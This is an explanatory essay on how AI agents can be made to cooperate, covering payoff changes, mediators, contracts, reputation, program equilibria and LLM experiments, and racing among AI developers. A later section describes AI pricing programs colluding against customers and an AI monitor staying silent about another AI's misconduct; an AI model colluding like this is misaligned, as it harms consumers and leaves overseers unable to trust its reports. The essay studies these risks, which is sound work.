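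Matrix games leave out most of what makes trust difficult in real work, and this is the hardest objection to answer. The prompt lists every payoff, and the model loses nothing if it scores badly. An agent that negotiates or writes software for someone has to work out how much harm a failure would do, and whether a partner that let it down was careless or dishonest. Affonso acknowledges that nobody has tested whether his results carry over to conversations with real money at stake, and he did not run his planned cover stories at scale.

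A better test would give two agents a real task for different users, let each decide whether to depend on the other's work, and vary only what a user loses if the other agent fails. None of the experiments above does this. Asking the agents what they would do is no substitute, because models in the collective-risk game could identify the better choice and still not make it.

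## What would make it safe for AI agents to cooperate?

Designers would like an agent that cooperates when its partner is likely enough to do the same, because an agent that always cooperates is easy to exploit and one that always defects loses the gains from working together. Training the agent to care about its partner's payoffs can help, but a selfish partner can exploit such an agent. Other proposals leave the agent's goals alone and either change the payoffs, so that it needs less confidence that its partner will cooperate, or give it better grounds for that confidence.

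The main research agendas include both kinds. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020) divides the field into understanding other agents, communicating with them, making credible commitments, and building institutions that support all three. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Lewis Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) is organized around what can go wrong: agents may fail to coordinate, come into conflict, or collude when people want them to compete. A mechanism that prevents coordination failures and conflict can make collusion more likely.

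### Changing the payoffs

The table starts from the prisoner's dilemma with T = 12, R = 10, P = 5 and S = 1. It shows how four changes affect the payoffs and the belief threshold p*.

| Change | T | R | P | S | p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 10 | 5 | 1 | no belief is high enough |
| An insurer pays an exploited cooperator 3 | 12 | 10 | 5 | 4 | no belief is high enough |
| Anyone who exploits a cooperator pays a fine of 3 | 9 | 10 | 5 | 1 | 0.8 |
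| Anyone who defects pays a fine of 3 | 9 | 10 | 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Anyone who exploits a cooperator pays the victim 3 | 9 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 0.5 |

Insurance fails here because an agent still gets 12 for defecting on a cooperator. In the stag hunt with T = 8, the same insurance would halve p*. A fine for exploitation removes the temptation to exploit but not the loss from being exploited, so an agent still has to be 80% sure that its partner will cooperate. Compensation reduces both the temptation and the loss. A fine for every defection lowers p* just as much as compensation does, but it also penalizes agents that defect only to protect themselves. If two agents still don't trust each other and both defect, each gets 2 instead of 5.

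Fines and compensation require someone who can detect a defection and make the defector pay. In *Infrastructure for AI Agents*, Chan and colleagues (2025) propose tying each agent to a person or company that can be held responsible. They also propose ways to undo an agent's actions, which would raise S directly.

Agents can also limit the loss themselves by starting small, which *Starting Small and Renegotiation* (Watson, 1999) analyzes. Suppose two agents play the stag hunt twice, first for a tenth of the normal payoffs and then for the full payoffs. A cautious agent hunts stag in the first round, and does so again only if its partner did too. If the partner always hunts hare, the cautious agent loses 0.4 instead of 4. Its strategy beats always hunting hare if the partner is more than 7% likely to use the same strategy. Without the trial round, the partner would have to be more than 67%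 likely to hunt stag for hunting stag to be the better choice.

A trial is much less useful in a one-off prisoner's dilemma. A partner that plans to defect can cooperate in the trial, giving up 0.2, and then defect for a payoff of 12 when the stakes are high.

### Mediators and contracts

A *mediator* is a third party that chooses an action for any agent that delegates the decision to it. Suppose the mediator announces that it will cooperate for both agents if both delegate, and defect for an agent that delegates alone. Two delegating agents get 10 each. An agent that delegates alone against a defector gets 5, the same as if it had defected itself. Delegating is therefore never worse than defecting, and it is better whenever the partner delegates too, so p* is zero, although the agents still have to trust the mediator.

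A *contract* leaves the choice to the agents but attaches payments to it. The last row of the table is a simple example. If the payment were more than 4, cooperating would be the better choice whatever the partner did.

In *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts*, Wyse, Bustos and colleagues (2026) had language models negotiate their own contracts. Two players cross a board of colored squares, and each move requires them to spend a chip of the matching color. On many boards, at least one player needs chips that only the other has. A player can promise to supply the chips for the other's later moves, but may break the promise.

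Some contracts were code that transferred the promised chip automatically, and a player that couldn't hand over the chip scored zero. Others were in ordinary language, and a judge model reread the negotiation each turn to decide whether the agreement covered the move. Wyse and colleagues found that contracts could produce better cooperation than trading alone. However, each model played only against a copy of itself, so the experiment provides little evidence about disputes between agents from different developers.

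### Reputation and identity

A record of past behavior helps an agent estimate how likely its partner is to cooperate. It also gives the partner a reason to behave well, because others will see what it does. Neither effect is reliable if an agent with a bad record can come back under a new name. Friedman and Resnick (2001) showed in *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* that when people can change names freely, communities have to treat newcomers with suspicion, which hurts honest newcomers too.

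Wyse and colleagues point out that people can create and delete AI agents at will, so they may lack the stable reputation that long-term cooperation needs. Verified identity would solve only part of the problem, because an agent can keep its name while its developer replaces the model behind it. GPT-5 Nano cooperated far less than GPT-4o Mini in Affonso's games, so anyone who judged the newer model by the older one's record would have expected too much cooperation. A useful record would have to identify the model and its instructions as well as the owner.

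Reputation systems also have to distinguish punishment from exploitation. An agent that defects on a known cheat looks like a cheat itself if others see only its last action. In theory, others can tell the difference by also looking at how its partner had behaved before.

### Programs that read each other

Unlike people, software can provide a full description of how it will decide. In a *program game*, each player submits a program that can read the other's code before choosing an action. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs such that neither player gains by submitting a different one. In *Robust program equilibrium*, Oesterheld (2018) credits the idea to Moshe Tennenholtz, who in 2004 proposed a program that cooperates if the other program is an exact copy of itself and otherwise defects. Later researchers call this program CliqueBot.

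If both players submit CliqueBot in the prisoner's dilemma above, both get 10. A player who submits anything else faces a defector and gets at most 5, so neither gains by switching, even if they play only once. CliqueBot also protects its owner, who gets 5 against a defector, as with the mediator. The players don't need to trust each other because each program reads the other's code before deciding whether to cooperate.

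CliqueBot's weakness is that it compares programs' text and ignores their behavior. *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents* (2016) gives the example of one program written in C++ and another in Python, which will defect on each other even if they follow the same rule. Two developers who have never met are unlikely to write identical code, so their programs would usually get 5 each.

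#### Cooperation by proof

A more robust program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it. Two FairBots seem to be stuck, since each needs a proof about the other first. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) sets out why they still cooperate:

1. Let C be the statement "FairBot cooperates with FairBot".
2. If C has a proof, FairBot will find it and cooperate, which makes C true. The proof system can establish this from FairBot's code.
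3. According to Löb's theorem, if a system can prove "if C is provable, then C is true", it can prove C itself.
4. C is therefore provable, so both programs find the proof and cooperate.

Real programs can't search for proofs forever. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues, 2026) describes DupocBot, which searches up to a fixed proof length for a proof that its opponent will cooperate and defects if it finds none. If the limit is high enough, two copies cooperate. No opponent can exploit DupocBot as long as the proof system never proves anything false.

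Proofs are much harder to find when the opponent is a large neural network, but even ordinary programs have been difficult to handle. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (Glass, 2026) describes a 2013 tournament in which programs received each other's code, but the top three ignored it and played randomly.

#### Cooperation by simulation

Oesterheld's solution is to run the other program instead of proving something about it. Two programs that always simulated each other would never finish, because each simulation would start another. His *ε-grounded FairBot* therefore cooperates immediately with a small probability ε, and otherwise runs its opponent's program and copies the result.

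When two of these programs meet, the first may simulate the second, which simulates the first, and so on. Eventually, one of them cooperates without simulating anything, and every program in the chain copies that move, so both players cooperate with certainty. If ε is 5%, the chain has 20 programs on average.

A player using this program is still exploited occasionally. With ε at 5%, the player gets 4.8 on average against a constant defector, who gets 5.35. A player choosing between this program and always defecting should submit the program if the other player is at least about 4% likely to submit it too. A smaller ε would reduce the risk further but make the simulations longer.

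The program can detect cooperation from programs whose code looks nothing like its own. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) proves that it forms a cooperative equilibrium with a proof-based FairBot, so developers don't have to agree on a method first.

Simulation is harder with three players, because a program that simulates two others, each of which simulates two more, may never finish if ε is small. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) solves this by letting all the programs read the same sequence of random numbers, which determines when they stop. Without a shared sequence, simulation can't achieve everything that exact copies can.

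### Language models as readers

Language models can read code that is too irregular for a proof. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) asked models to predict whether each of 239 programs for the repeated prisoner's dilemma would cooperate throughout ten rounds with a partner that always cooperates. OpenAI's o4-mini was right 88% of the time, and 84% of the time when the researchers replaced every name in the code with a meaningless string.

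Reading a partner's code can be useful even if the agent sometimes misjudges it. Suppose an agent misjudges 12% of its partners at random and cooperates only with those it thinks will cooperate. In the one-shot prisoner's dilemma above, it would do better than an agent that always defects if at least 13% of its possible partners used the same rule. But the programs in the test were not written to deceive the model reading them. A partner that knew which kinds of code a model misreads could write its own code that way.

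Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had a model, Kimi K2, write programs for repeated games and revise them after seeing the opponent's code. Agents told to use deception exploited cooperative ones only moderately. In a simulation where successful types spread, both the cooperative and the deceptive type could persist in the prisoner's dilemma. In a more complex coin-collecting game, agents told only to maximize their score displaced both. After the first round of revisions, the programs relied less on their opponents' code and more on past play, so some of the cooperation probably came from playing repeatedly rather than from reading code.

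Glass replaced code with strategies in plain English. One player could either split 60 units equally or keep them all. A judge model, Claude Opus 4.6, determined the choice by applying that player's strategy to the text of the other's. Every pair of strategies played in both roles. Of the nine strategies, "share if and only if the recipient would share with me" scored highest. Always keeping everything came last, and always sharing came second to last because four of the nine strategies kept all 60 units when paired with it. An agent that openly promises to cooperate whatever happens gives others no reason to cooperate in return.

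Under these payoffs, agents gave up little by cooperating conditionally, since receiving one share made up for giving about five. Glass also identifies a problem with the winning rule. If two agents each share only if the other would, their rules allow them either to both share or to both refuse. The judge chose sharing, although the text didn't require it.

### Which mechanisms help most?

*CoopEval*, the most direct comparison so far, tested six models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash, in four games where self-interest works against cooperation, such as the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game. Models proposed their own mediators and contracts and voted on which to use. In one version of reputation, models saw only what their partner had done in earlier rounds. In the other, they also saw how their partner's past partners had behaved.

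The second column below shows average payoffs on a scale from 0% (everyone defects) to 100% (everyone cooperates). The third shows the result after a simulation in which users switch to the more successful models. The last shows the average payoff in a separate stag hunt.

| Mechanism | Four dilemmas | After users switch models | Stag hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 2% | 3.67 |
| Reputation, with past partners' records | 23% | – | 4.89 |
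| Reputation, partner's own record only | 32% | – | 4.96 |
| Repetition with the same partner | 59% | 99% | 4.79 |
| Mediator | 70% | 100% | 4.71 |
| Contract | 80% | 100% | 4.33 |

Contracts did best in the four dilemmas but helped least in the stag hunt, where reputation did best. This fits the stag hunt's incentives, since players defect out of fear rather than temptation, and evidence about the partner can be enough to reassure them. Complexity probably contributed too, since contracts in the stag hunt failed mainly with two weaker models, GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B.

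In theory, all of these mechanisms can support full cooperation if the games last long enough, apart from some technical differences. The large gaps in the table therefore come from how the models used the mechanisms. More information about past partners made reputation less effective, although it should help models recognize justified punishment. The models also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record.

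The averages combine unequal results. On the same scale, Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning reached 114% under contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached 56% and GPT-4o 45%. A contract's terms can therefore leave an agent worse off than others even when everyone keeps to them.

The comparison also favors contracts and mediators because the experimenters enforced them perfectly and at no cost. Repetition needs no outside enforcement, and it nearly matched them once users could switch to better models. It may be the more practical choice for agents that will meet again. Similarity scores need no enforcement either, but Kundu and colleagues found that models can respond even to meaningless scores.

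### When cooperation hurts someone else

Two shops that keep their prices high are cooperating at their customers' expense. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues let Q-learning programs set prices in a simulated market. Without communicating, the programs learned to charge more than the competitive price, and they typically gained 70–90% of the extra profit a monopoly would have made. When the researchers made one program cut its price, the other cut its price too, and then both gradually raised their prices again.

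The programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds to learn this, and Kasberger and colleagues' results suggest that such cooperation depends heavily on how programs explore and whether they keep the same partner. But there is also evidence from a real market. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) found that where two or three German gas stations competed, profit margins rose only if all of them appeared to have adopted pricing software. Language models may not need long training, since Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) found in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that the models quickly reached high prices in simulated markets.

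The same problem arises when one AI system checks another's work. If each would gain by reporting the other, they are in a prisoner's dilemma where cooperating means both staying silent. The people in charge then want cooperation to be risky, so they might reward reporting or limit what the agents can learn about each other. Duclaux and colleagues found in experiments that programs with more information about each other could sustain more cooperation, and therefore more collusion. Developers therefore have to decide which agents should be able to make binding agreements, and about what, rather than make all agents as transparent to each other as possible.

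### Would AI developers slow down together?

Some developers and governments might slow down AI development if they were confident that their rivals would too. Slowing down is cooperating, and racing is defecting. The situation is a stag hunt if a developer would rather have everyone slow down (R) than race alone (T), and a prisoner's dilemma if it would rather race alone.

Suppose R = 10, P = 5 and S = 1, winning the race safely is worth 16, and a disaster is worth 0. If racing alone leads to disaster with probability r, then T = 16(1 − r). The game is a prisoner's dilemma when r = 1/4 (T = 12) and a stag hunt when r = 1/2 (T = 8), with the boundary at r = 3/8. A fuller model would let r affect the other payoffs too, since a disaster would also harm those who had slowed down.

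Katzke and Futerman (2024) defend the stag hunt reading in *The Manhattan Trap*. They argue that a system powerful enough to give one state a decisive advantage would also be dangerous enough to make racing for it self-defeating, through war or loss of control. They conclude that states face a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner (2024) considers an international safety treaty fanciful because a state that broke out of it could gain a decisive lead. He doesn't present a payoff table, but his argument implies that T is larger than R.

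*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that make cooperation more likely. One is trust, and the other four correspond to a high R, a high S, a low T and a low P. Companies and governments could therefore change the game they are in as well as try to identify it.

On the stag hunt reading, cooperation also requires developers to agree that the risk is high and to know that they agree. If one developer puts the risk at one half and its rival puts it at one quarter, the rival will race whatever the first does, so the first developer's best reply is to race too. Even developers who agree may not know it. In Baliga and Sjöström's model of arms races, a few hostile leaders were enough to make everyone build weapons. Convincing evidence about the danger would help most if all the developers could see that the others had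 accepted it.

#### What verification changes

Suppose inspectors catch a secret racer with probability d, early enough for the other side to start racing too, so that both get 5. Inspections then reduce both the gain from cheating and the loss from being cheated. A developer will slow down only if it is sure enough that its rival will too, and the table shows how sure it must be.

| Chance of catching a cheater early (d) | Prisoner's dilemma (T = 12) | Stag hunt (T = 8) |
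|---|---|---|
| 0 | no belief is high enough | 67% |
| 25% | no belief is high enough | 52% |
| 50% | 57% | 36% |
| 80% | 18% | 15% |

Any improvement in verification helps in the stag hunt, but in the prisoner's dilemma it doesn't change the decision until d, the share of cheaters caught in time, passes 2/7 (about 29%) and the game becomes a stag hunt. Once inspectors catch 80% of cheaters in time, cooperation requires almost the same level of trust whichever game the two sides started in. Whether they started in a stag hunt or a prisoner's dilemma therefore matters most when verification is weak. These figures assume that the side that was cheated can start racing again quickly. If it has dismissed its staff or given up its chips, detection may come too late.

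Inspections can also reveal too much. In *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman model teams that can move faster by taking fewer safety precautions. In the model, the danger can increase when teams know more about each other's capabilities. Inspectors would therefore need to confirm that a rival has slowed down without revealing how advanced its systems are.

Shavit (2023) proposes a way to do this in *What Does It Take to Catch a Chinchilla?* Specialized chips would keep occasional records of a model during training, and inspectors could use them to check whether a large training run had followed the rules, while the model stayed confidential. This would work best for projects that need many chips in known locations. If better methods let a developer make the same progress with fewer chips, the training run would be easier to hide, and d would fall.
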